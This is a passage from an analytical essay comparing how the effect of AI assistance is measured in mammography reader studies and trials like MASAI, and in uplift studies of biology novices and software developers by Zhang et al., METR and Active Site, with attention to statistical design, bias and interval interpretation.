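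Neither study compared the gain from software in the laboratory with the gain in the clinic, so they don't show how well one predicts the other. A radiologist could be less careful in a laboratory and still benefit just as much from the software. The evidence does support giving readers in a study the earlier images and other information they would have in the clinic.

### When cancer is common in the study

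Prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, also changes how people read. In VIPER, the FDA project that compared film with digital mammography, the researchers told radiologists roughly how common cancer was in each set. Gallas and colleagues could then compare the results with those from the DMIST screening trial. These are the figures for digital mammograms of women with dense breasts:

| Setting | Share with cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
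|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMIST, in the clinic | 0.8% | 57% | 91% | 0.78 |
| VIPER, low prevalence | 10.6% | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| VIPER, medium prevalence | 26.6% | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| VIPER, high prevalence | 45.6% | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |

As the proportion of cancer cases in the laboratory rose, radiologists recalled more women. They found more of the cancers but also raised more false alarms. The AUC stayed almost the same, as one would expect if the only change was that they had become more willing to recall women.

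Specificity differs much more between clinic and laboratory than within the laboratory. It falls by 30 points between DMIST and the low-prevalence set, then by only eight more as prevalence rises to 45.6%. Prevalence probably doesn't explain the whole gap between clinic and laboratory. VIPER's radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and their false alarms didn't lead to biopsies. A few of them recalled more than 90% of healthy women, a rate that would be unacceptable in a screening programme.

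The effect also occurs outside experiments on enriched sets. Willis (2012) found that junior doctors' accuracy in interpreting X-rays varied with how common abnormal results were. Willis considered the most plausible explanation to be that doctors adjust their threshold in response to earlier test results.

The FDA's preference for AUC as a primary endpoint makes sense in light of VIPER, because enrichment shifts sensitivity and specificity far more than AUC. But a clinic can't predict from even a stable AUC how its radiologists will perform at the threshold they use. AUC covers every possible threshold, whereas American radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study recalled about 9% of women. Software could raise AUC without helping a screening clinic if it improved readers' ranking of cases only at thresholds where they would recall half of all women.

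### Ignoring the marks and relying on them

Enrichment also makes the software's marks more believable. In the study with 19 radiologists, 18 of the software's 340 marks, or about one in 19, were on visible signs of a cancer. In a clinic, 1,000 mammograms might include about five cancers and produce at least 2,000 marks. Even if the software marked every cancer on both of the usual views, at most about one mark in 200 would be correct. A radiologist who learns this from experience has good reason to give the marks less attention.

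Some radiologists seem to have disregarded the software's marks. That would explain why the marks made no difference in the DMIST reader study and why recall rates with and without the software were nearly identical in Lehman and colleagues' data. The additional recalls and biopsies in Fenton's study suggest that radiologists who were new to the software took more of its false marks seriously.

Radiologists can also rely on the software when it marks nothing. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and others (2006), in which radiologists were significantly less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. This applied to lesions without calcifications, the small deposits of calcium that the older software was good at marking. A woman's cancer is missed if a radiologist would have recalled her without the software but doesn't because it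 marked nothing. This would explain why sensitivity was lower with the software among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it, though differences between their clinics might explain it too.

These effects can cancel out. If the marks prompt a radiologist to find three cancers she would have missed, but the absence of marks leads her to dismiss three she would have found, her sensitivity is the same as if she had ignored the software. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing aided and unaided readings of the same image, grouped by whether the software marked the cancer. Observational studies can't easily do this, because each woman's mammogram usually has only one official reading.

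### The MASAI trial in Sweden

Newer software, trained on large collections of images, has now gone through a randomised trial called MASAI. Swedish researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with Transpara, an AI product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. According to Lund University, Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

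In early results, radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and the programme found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that the programme misses fewer dangerous ones, so the researchers followed the women to count interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson) reported the final results in January 2026. The comparison tested for non-inferiority, meaning that screening with AI is not worse than standard screening by more than a set margin. AI-supported screening met that criterion, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without AI, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval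 cancer rate* (2026). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than the 73.8% under standard screening, according to epocrates. The rates of detected and interval cancers imply a sensitivity of about 80% with AI.

The trial gives good evidence that replacing many second readings with AI did not cause a large increase in missed cancers, but it doesn't show that AI reduced them. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so few that the 95% interval runs from roughly 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. FemTech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial* repeats the manufacturer's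 claim of a 27% fall in aggressive interval cancers, but claims about subtypes rest on even fewer women.

Standard screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, judging by its sensitivity and interval cancer rate, so the 29% increase in detection means about 1.4 more per 1,000. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these possibilities.

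### What changed between the two generations

The software itself is more accurate. In the study with 19 radiologists, the older kind marked something in 82% of the women without cancer and missed almost half of the cancers, admittedly difficult ones. For comparison, a recent reader study in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* tested newer AI on images from 319 patients, 159 of whom had a malignant lesion:

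| | AUC |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 0.801 |
| Radiologists with AI | 0.880 |
| AI alone | 0.911 |

With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by 18.7 points and their specificity by 2.6, so they were not just recalling more patients. Subspecialists gained less. The radiologists waited 12 months between readings, rather than the four weeks the FDA recommends, so memory is unlikely to have produced the gain. One limitation is that half of the patients had cancer. And although the radiologists did better with AI than without it, they still scored lower than the AI alone.

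The software's role has also changed. Older software marked mammograms that a radiologist would read anyway, so it couldn't reduce the amount of reading and could easily add recalls. In MASAI, the AI's risk score determined whether a second radiologist read the mammogram. A radiologist could dismiss a bad mark from the older software, but when the AI wrongly gives a mammogram a low risk score, no second radiologist sees it to correct the error.

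The studies also made different comparisons, so comparing their results can give the newer software too much credit. The American studies compared one radiologist with software to one without, while MASAI compared AI-supported reading to reading by two radiologists. Older software had already done well in a similar comparison. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomized UK trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with the software could match two. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) reports that performance was comparable.

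The same generation of software seemed useless in American clinics and useful in a British trial. Both can be true, since software that adds little to a single reader may be good enough to replace a second reader who also adds little. Better accuracy is the more likely reason that MASAI found 29% more cancers than double reading, rather than just matching it. No trial has separated the effects of accuracy and workflow by testing old and new software in the same role.

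### What only a field trial can measure

A reader study is much better at isolating the effect of software on judgement, because the same people read the same images with and without it. It is also far more efficient when disease is rare. In the split-plot trial, 36 readers made 900 aided readings of mammograms from 100 women with cancer. Fenton's team had records of more than 31,000 mammograms read with software, but only 156 were from women with cancer. The team estimated that measuring the effect on sensitivity properly would require about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software.

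That efficiency depends on enrichment, so a hospital can't use the study to predict how many women its radiologists will recall or send for a biopsy. The study also can't show how radiologists will treat the software's marks after a year in which nearly all of them were wrong. It is even less able to measure the software's effect on interval cancers, because the diagnoses in a study of stored images are already known and the readings change nobody's care.

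A randomised field trial measures these outcomes directly, but only for the system it tests. MASAI can't show whether the risk scores or the marks produced the gain, because the AI group had both. It randomised women rather than radiologists or hospitals, so even with 105,934 participants it provides little information about how much results would vary between other readers. Another country could follow the same protocol and get a different result, particularly if only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram there.

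In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton argued in 2015 that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice. The United States had done the reverse with the older software, and Lehman and colleagues estimated that by 2015 it was spending more than $400 million a year on it. But field evidence arrives slowly. The software in Fenton's study dated from 2002 or earlier, and its manufacturer had updated it by the time the results appeared in 2007. A hospital deciding whether to install the new version would have had to rely on a reader study or wait for another field trial.

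## Uplift studies with many tasks per person: biology problem sets and software work

The uplift studies most like a reader study are *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) and a series of trials in which the research organisation METR timed software developers. In both, some or all of the participants worked through many tasks, with AI on some and without it on others. Zhang, Knight and colleagues studied how much language models help people with little biology training to solve hard biology problems at a computer. Language models change even faster than mammography software, and when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection, the researchers added it to the study.

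### Why nobody can solve the same problem twice

A radiologist can usefully read the same mammogram twice. Each reading is short, nobody reveals the answer, and after four weeks of other images the radiologist has probably forgotten the mammogram. But someone who has spent three hours on a biology problem will remember the answer, or at least how they found it, and a programmer who has fixed a bug already has the fix. If they repeated the task, AI would seem to save nearly all the work if they used it only on the second attempt, and would seem useless if they used it only on the first.

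Researchers can instead adapt the crossover design, giving each person different tasks in the two conditions:

| | First session: tasks 1–10 | Second session: tasks 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | With AI | Without AI |
| **Group B** | Without AI | With AI |

Suppose people without AI solve 70% of the first ten tasks and 50% of the last ten, and AI raises both rates by ten points. Group A uses AI on the first ten tasks, so it solves 80% with AI and 50% without it, a gain of 30 points. Group B uses AI on the last ten, so it solves 60% with AI and 70% without it, a loss of ten points. The average of the two is a gain of ten points, which is the true effect. Differences in general skill also cancel, as in a reader study.

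Each person does a given task in only one condition, so her luck with that task affects only one side of the comparison. If she happens to know the method that task 3 requires, for example, she will do well on it in whichever condition she gets. In a fully crossed reader study, she would have that advantage in both readings, and it would cancel when her gain is calculated. Because it doesn't cancel here, the study needs more people or more tasks to be equally precise.

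### Novices on biology problems

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. In one condition, participants could use several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and eventually Claude Opus 4. In the other, they had the internet but no language models, and had to avoid Google's AI summaries. The tasks came from eight problem sets relevant to biosecurity, from multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods to long programming and design exercises. Participants fell into two groups, which followed different designs:

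| | Ten people, mostly without a science background | 47 people with a science or technical background who could program |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | 206 questions from six sets | Three programming tasks and one long design exercise |
| **Time limit per task** | 1.5 to 6 hours | 5 to 13 hours |
| **Tasks per person** | Many, over two months | Usually one |
| **Condition** | Alternated from one task to the next | One per person, assigned at random |
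| **People per task** | Usually two | 15 |

Overall, participants got about 5% of answers right without language models and just over 17% with them, so accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models. Zhang and colleagues describe participants as 4.16 times more accurate with the models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer with and without the models, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

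The gain varied greatly between problem sets. On questions about practical virology, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, and on questions about human pathogens from 10.4% to 41.3%. The largest gain, from 16.7% to 77.8%, came from a single programming task. On the long design exercise, participants with language models scored slightly lower than those without, at 53.4% against 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it.

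Novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the virology questions, for example, the experts averaged 22.2%. But the experts could not use language models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison therefore shows what novices can achieve with AI and plenty of time, not that they would beat experts given the same time.

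The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On molecular biology questions the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%, and on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, they were 60.5% and 42.2%. The study found augmentation but usually no complementarity. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence of complementarity, because the study used only 18 of these questions and a few participants found some of them posted in full online.

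Participants may have lost points by trusting the models too little. About 83% of those with language models tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. About 90% showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. These percentages are out of 77, but the whole study had only 57 participants, so the analysis evidently counted some people more than once.

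### Many questions for ten people, few tasks for 47

The design for the ten people who answered written questions is close to the rotation described above. Each person worked in both conditions, and most questions had two participants, presumably one in each condition. The main difference is that participants alternated between conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one.

Each of the 47 programmers worked in only one condition, so people were nested within conditions. Both conditions included the same four tasks, so differences in task difficulty cancelled out, but differences in skill between programmers did not, as in the unpaired design from the mammography section.

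The written part of the study has 206 questions but only ten people, while the programming part has more people but only four tasks.

Zhang and colleagues mention adjusting the main interval for variability but don't otherwise explain how they calculated it, so it is unclear whether they treated people, questions, or both as random. They did treat both as random when they analysed how participants wrote, for instance whether answers were longer with AI. A similar model for accuracy would have produced an interval that was easier to interpret.

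Even an interval that treated both participants and questions as random would apply only to similar novices answering similar questions. Every task had an answer that someone could mark, and participants did all of them at a computer. Zhang and colleagues also chose the eight problem sets deliberately, so the interval can't reflect how much the gain would change with different sets, and the long design exercise suggests the gain could change a lot.

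### Developers working on their own projects

METR used more realistic tasks than Zhang and colleagues. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large public software projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years. Each programmer listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

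The developers, who were paid $150 an hour, completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

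Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

**log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + ε**

*AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and exp(β) − 1 is the proportional change in time, here 0.19. The model includes the forecast because no task was done in both conditions. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. A simple comparison of average times shows a slowdown of 34%, and Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between this and the 19% to the difference in difficulty. Reader studies avoid this problem because the same scans appear in both conditions.

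Randomising by task rather than by developer largely cancelled differences in speed between developers. Each developer's tasks were only roughly balanced between the two conditions, and one developer completed nine with AI and two without. But Becker and colleagues got a similar result from a similar regression that included a separate term for each developer.

### What the slowdown applies to

Every developer worked in both conditions, but each task was assigned to only one developer and one condition. Among the radiology designs, this is most similar to the hybrid design, in which each reader has a separate set of cases. Because developers shared no tasks, an unusual task could affect only one developer's result. But nobody can tell whether a developer was slowed down because of how they used AI or because their project was difficult for AI. In the MRI study, all five radiologists read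 the same patients, so differences in patients could not explain the differences between their gains.

The main interval treats tasks as random and developers as fixed. Becker and colleagues calculated it as if each task were an independent observation, and they note that they did not choose the developers at random. The interval therefore covers further tasks of the same kind by these 16 people. It also gives more weight to developers who did more tasks, whereas a standard reader study weights every reader equally. Eight of the 16 developers did two thirds of the tasks, and the number per developer ranged from two to 28.

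Becker and colleagues also tried methods that account for the developers being a sample. Grouping the tasks by developer gave similar intervals. Repeatedly redrawing developers, and then tasks within each developer, gave somewhat wider ones. The original interval starts at 2%, so it doesn't have to widen much to include zero. About three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, which makes it unlikely that one or two people produced the whole result, but 16 developers is a small sample.

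The tasks also covered only part of the developers' work. METR asked developers to split anything longer than two hours, so the tasks came from what one developer called "the small end". The study excluded reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers often knew things about them that the AI did not. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed developers most on the kinds of task they knew best, and therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

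### Developers who won't work without AI

The models in that trial are now far out of date, and METR has tried to repeat the measurement. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the attempt in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. From August 2025, METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial:

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
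|---|---|---|
| **First trial, 16 developers** | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| **Second trial, 10 returning developers** | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| **Second trial, 47 new developers** | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers them unreliable for a more basic reason: many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

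Holding back tasks biases the result because developers hold back the ones on which they expect AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the saving on the remaining seven is only 14%. Even with a flawless statistical analysis, the interval would apply only to the tasks that developers were willing to submit.

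Developers seem to predict which tasks AI will help with well enough for the withheld tasks to matter. In the first trial they were wrong about the average effect, but the more a developer expected AI to help on a task, the less it slowed them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit. If the withheld tasks were more like the tasks with a large predicted benefit, the true average speed-up was higher than METR measured.

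METR (2026) also describes problems that arose after it had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they abandoned the hardest ones, unaided work would look faster than it was. Other developers ran AI agents in the background while doing unrelated work, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been in its estimates from a year earlier, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much faster.

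Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial gives good reason to distrust people's estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates had been. Value is also different from speed, since AI may lead people to take on different work.

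In METR's latest design, no one has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours each to make the same program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

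Because everyone does the same task, participants can't keep tasks that suit AI out of the study. But the pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with using no AI. With only one task, it also can't show how much the difference between the models would vary across other research work. And because each participant used only one model, differences in skill between people no longer cancel out.

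### Learning that carries over

Giving participants new tasks in the second condition stops them from reusing answers, but they may still reuse what they learned. If a language model explains a laboratory method during one question, a participant can use that explanation to answer a later question without AI.

Suppose AI adds ten points, and people who have used it score four points higher on later tasks without it. In the rotation shown at the start of this section, group A begins with AI, so its unaided score in the second session is four points too high and its measured gain is only six. Group B begins without AI and gains the full ten. The average measured gain is eight, two points below the true effect. Ordinary practice wouldn't cause this error because it cancels out across the two groups, as it does in the FDA's crossover design.

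A longer gap between sessions is less useful here than in radiology, because people can keep a skill for years, while four weeks may be enough to forget a mammogram. Researchers can instead compare the two groups in the first session only, before anyone has switched. This avoids carry-over between the conditions, but it compares different people, so it loses the precision that the rotation was meant to provide.

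The ten people who alternated between conditions in Zhang and colleagues' study had many chances to carry knowledge from one to the other, but the published examples of their notes suggest they may not have learned much. After a question about pathogens, one participant reported that they had found answers more than learned the principles behind them. Another said the models' explanations had improved their understanding a little. If these notes are typical, the study understates the gain only slightly, but there are too few of them to be sure.

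METR also checked whether developers got better at using AI during the first trial. The slowdown hardly changed when METR left out up to the first eight tasks that each developer did with AI. The only developer then known to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He had been slower with AI, and including him reduced the apparent benefit of experience to about zero.

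Carry-over can also make AI look better than it is. Becker and colleagues note that programmers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it, which would widen the difference between the conditions. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. His habits came from his everyday work, so changing the order of tasks within the study could not have removed them.

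When an AI company is deciding whether to release a model, the relevant uplift includes what people learn from the model. If a study moves people between conditions, some of that learning improves their performance on tasks without AI, so the study underestimates the uplift. Researchers can avoid this by assigning each person to one condition for the whole study, as in the eight-week laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). METR considered doing the same with its developers, but expected that even more of them would refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI on every task.

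## The eight-week laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Laboratory novices had less reason than METR's programmers to refuse to work without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week trial by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Active Site, in which each of 153 participants stayed in one condition throughout. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 76 to use only the internet. In each group, 64 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, so dropout was similar.

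AI companies worry that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues tested the skills involved, using harmless materials and models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but had to find a method and choose materials themselves. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up task in measuring liquids and an extra task in measuring RNA.

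Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered its main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Their reference standard came mostly from laboratory instruments, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group.

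### Nine completions

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the workflow (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A one-sided test for a benefit from AI gave a p-value of 0.759. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had expected many more completions. They chose the size of the trial from pilot work, and a companion study asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, to predict the result:

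| | Internet only | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning assumption** | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| **Forecast** | 12.0% | 27.0% | 15.0 | 2.25 |
| **Result (95% interval)** | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The result rules out both predicted gains in percentage points, but neither predicted ratio. Percentage points are more useful to a company estimating how many more people could do harm with its model, because they measure additional successes. Even so, a gain of 6.9 points would mean 69 more successes per 1,000 novices who tried.

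With so few completions, the trial could detect only a very large effect. Given five completions in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for significance at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues estimate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

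Estimates from the pilot work were far too high for two of the three core tasks. They suggested that 58.5% of people without AI would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. The estimate for growing cells, 53%, was close to the actual 55%.

### Individual tasks and steps

More people succeeded at single tasks than at the whole workflow, so the results for those tasks are more precise:

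| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measuring liquids** | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| **Growing cells** | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| **Assembling DNA** | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| **Producing a virus** | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| **Measuring RNA** | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the p-value was 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for those who attended nearly every session. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. However, the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, and that many comparisons would occasionally produce a low p-value by chance.

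Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. (The figure in Active Site's own summary of the trial is 16 of 17.) The steps are not separate tests, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it. If a few more people in the AI group start a task, that group can lead at every later step. A better analysis uses only the furthest step each person reached, and it gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

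After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They assumed that AI's effects on the tasks vary around a shared average, so the more frequent successes could improve the estimates for the rare ones. For the core workflow, they estimated that AI multiplied the completion rate by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. The raw ratio was 0.79. The model's estimate is above 1 because the AI group did better on two of the three core tasks, which suggests that its one fewer completion was due to chance.

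People differed so much in skill that luck could easily have decided the result. Active Site explains the low completion rate by multiplying the success rates for the three tasks, which would be correct only if success at one were unrelated to success at another. But nobody could attempt the virus task without first growing cells, and the same people tended to succeed at both the virus task and DNA assembly. If success at those two had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have finished the workflow, but four finished in one group and five in the other. These differences in skill don't cancel out as they would in a crossed reader study, so the result could depend on which group a few unusually capable people happened to join.

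### One workflow and no variation between cases

The trial had 153 readers but only one case for its main outcome, because everyone attempted the same workflow. The written part of Zhang and colleagues' study was the reverse, with ten people and 206 questions.

Suppose AI raises completion by an average of five points across many comparable workflows, but the effect varies between them with a standard deviation of eight points. A trial of one workflow with unlimited participants could measure the effect on that workflow exactly. As an estimate of the average effect, the result would still have a standard error of eight points, because the variance between workflows is divided by the number of workflows, which is one. The researchers also couldn't estimate that variance from a single workflow, so they would have to treat the workflow as a fixed case and limit their conclusion to it.

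Hong and colleagues use their Bayesian model to predict AI's effect on a similar task outside the trial. They estimate a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and conclude that AI probably does not improve success on a typical task of this kind by more than 2.6 times. But the model's estimate of how much the effect varies between tasks is based on only five tasks, as few as the radiologists in the MRI study. The interval therefore depends heavily on the model's prior assumptions about that variation.

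The researchers chose the five tasks to represent parts of one procedure, so the tasks are also not a random sample. Participants decided which task to attempt at any time, and some tasks became available later than others, so a difference in results between two tasks may reflect timing rather than how well AI helps with each. The trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

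An attacker could choose a different route. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. To estimate variation between routes, researchers would need to test several workflows, each with different people. They would also need to recruit many more people or measure partial progress, because at a completion rate of 6% each workflow would otherwise have almost no completions to analyze.

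### AI use in the control group

In a drug trial, people in the control group usually can't get the drug elsewhere. The practitioner who warned about unstudied routes also expected cheating to be a much greater problem when the treatment is a language model, which anyone can open on a phone. If people in the control group use AI, the measured difference between the groups shrinks.

Active Site blocked language models on its laptops and network, put the groups in separate rooms and told participants not to study the tasks at home. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI at least once, 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. Excluding those four from the analysis did not change any conclusion.

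People may not admit to breaking the rules, but only much more widespread cheating could have hidden a large benefit from AI. If AI had raised success by ten points, and all 11 people who either admitted using it or didn't answer had used it as much as the AI group did, the measured gain would still have been about 8.6 points.

Practitioners suggested letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they had used AI, so that researchers could exclude their data. Excluding them could bias the results, because the most determined people may also be the most likely to cheat, and removing them from only one group would make that group look less capable. It is safer to report the results both with and without these participants, as Hong and colleagues did.

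### Uneven skill with AI

Everyone in the trial received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups. Even so, some people in the AI group hardly used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot what had gone wrong.

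Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells, and took this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and benefit. But the data are too imprecise to be strong evidence either way. A typical difference in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. People who were struggling may also have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

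Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description. The models also often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, the only task at which the AI group did worse.

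A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner may gain little from a model but succeed with it after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can measure people's skill beforehand and randomise within each skill level, so that neither group gets more of the experienced users. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show what people will be able to do with more practice. A company that keeps a model available for years needs to know this too, and an eight-week trial of novices can measure only the start of their learning.

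### Models that change faster than trials

During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers gave the AI group access to both. Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end. Everyone in the group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the control group remained fair. But the result reflects a changing set of models, so it doesn't show how the trial would have turned out if the group had had GPT-5 from the start.

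Developers can also change a model without announcing it. One practitioner noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens partway through a trial, participants who start at different times use different products under the same name. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want developers to keep a fixed version available throughout a study.

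Even with a fixed version, a trial may finish too late to affect a release. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, writes in an account for METR that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Active Site's laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. The project took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Righetti considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since he estimates that LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions in Zhang and colleagues' study, cost more, at $2.9 million.

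More recent releases leave little more time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to evaluate its ability to do AI research. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of its successor, Mythos 5.2, on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic announced the model's release on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Seven weeks would have been too short for Active Site's laboratory sessions, even without recruitment or analysis. Mythos 5.2 came out only ten weeks after METR published its summary of Mythos 5.1.

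Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases. Companies would keep testing each new model on sets of questions, and the trials would show how well the scores on those questions predict what people can do with a model's help. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release. It can't tighten them once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model themselves.

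The proposal is sensible, but one trial with one group of models gives only a single comparison between question scores and human performance. Researchers would need results for several models to see whether higher scores go with more uplift. Righetti says that adding a model costs little once a team has recruited its participants. But it also makes the results less precise because it splits the same participants into more groups, and Active Site's groups were already too small.

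### Description instead of hypothesis tests

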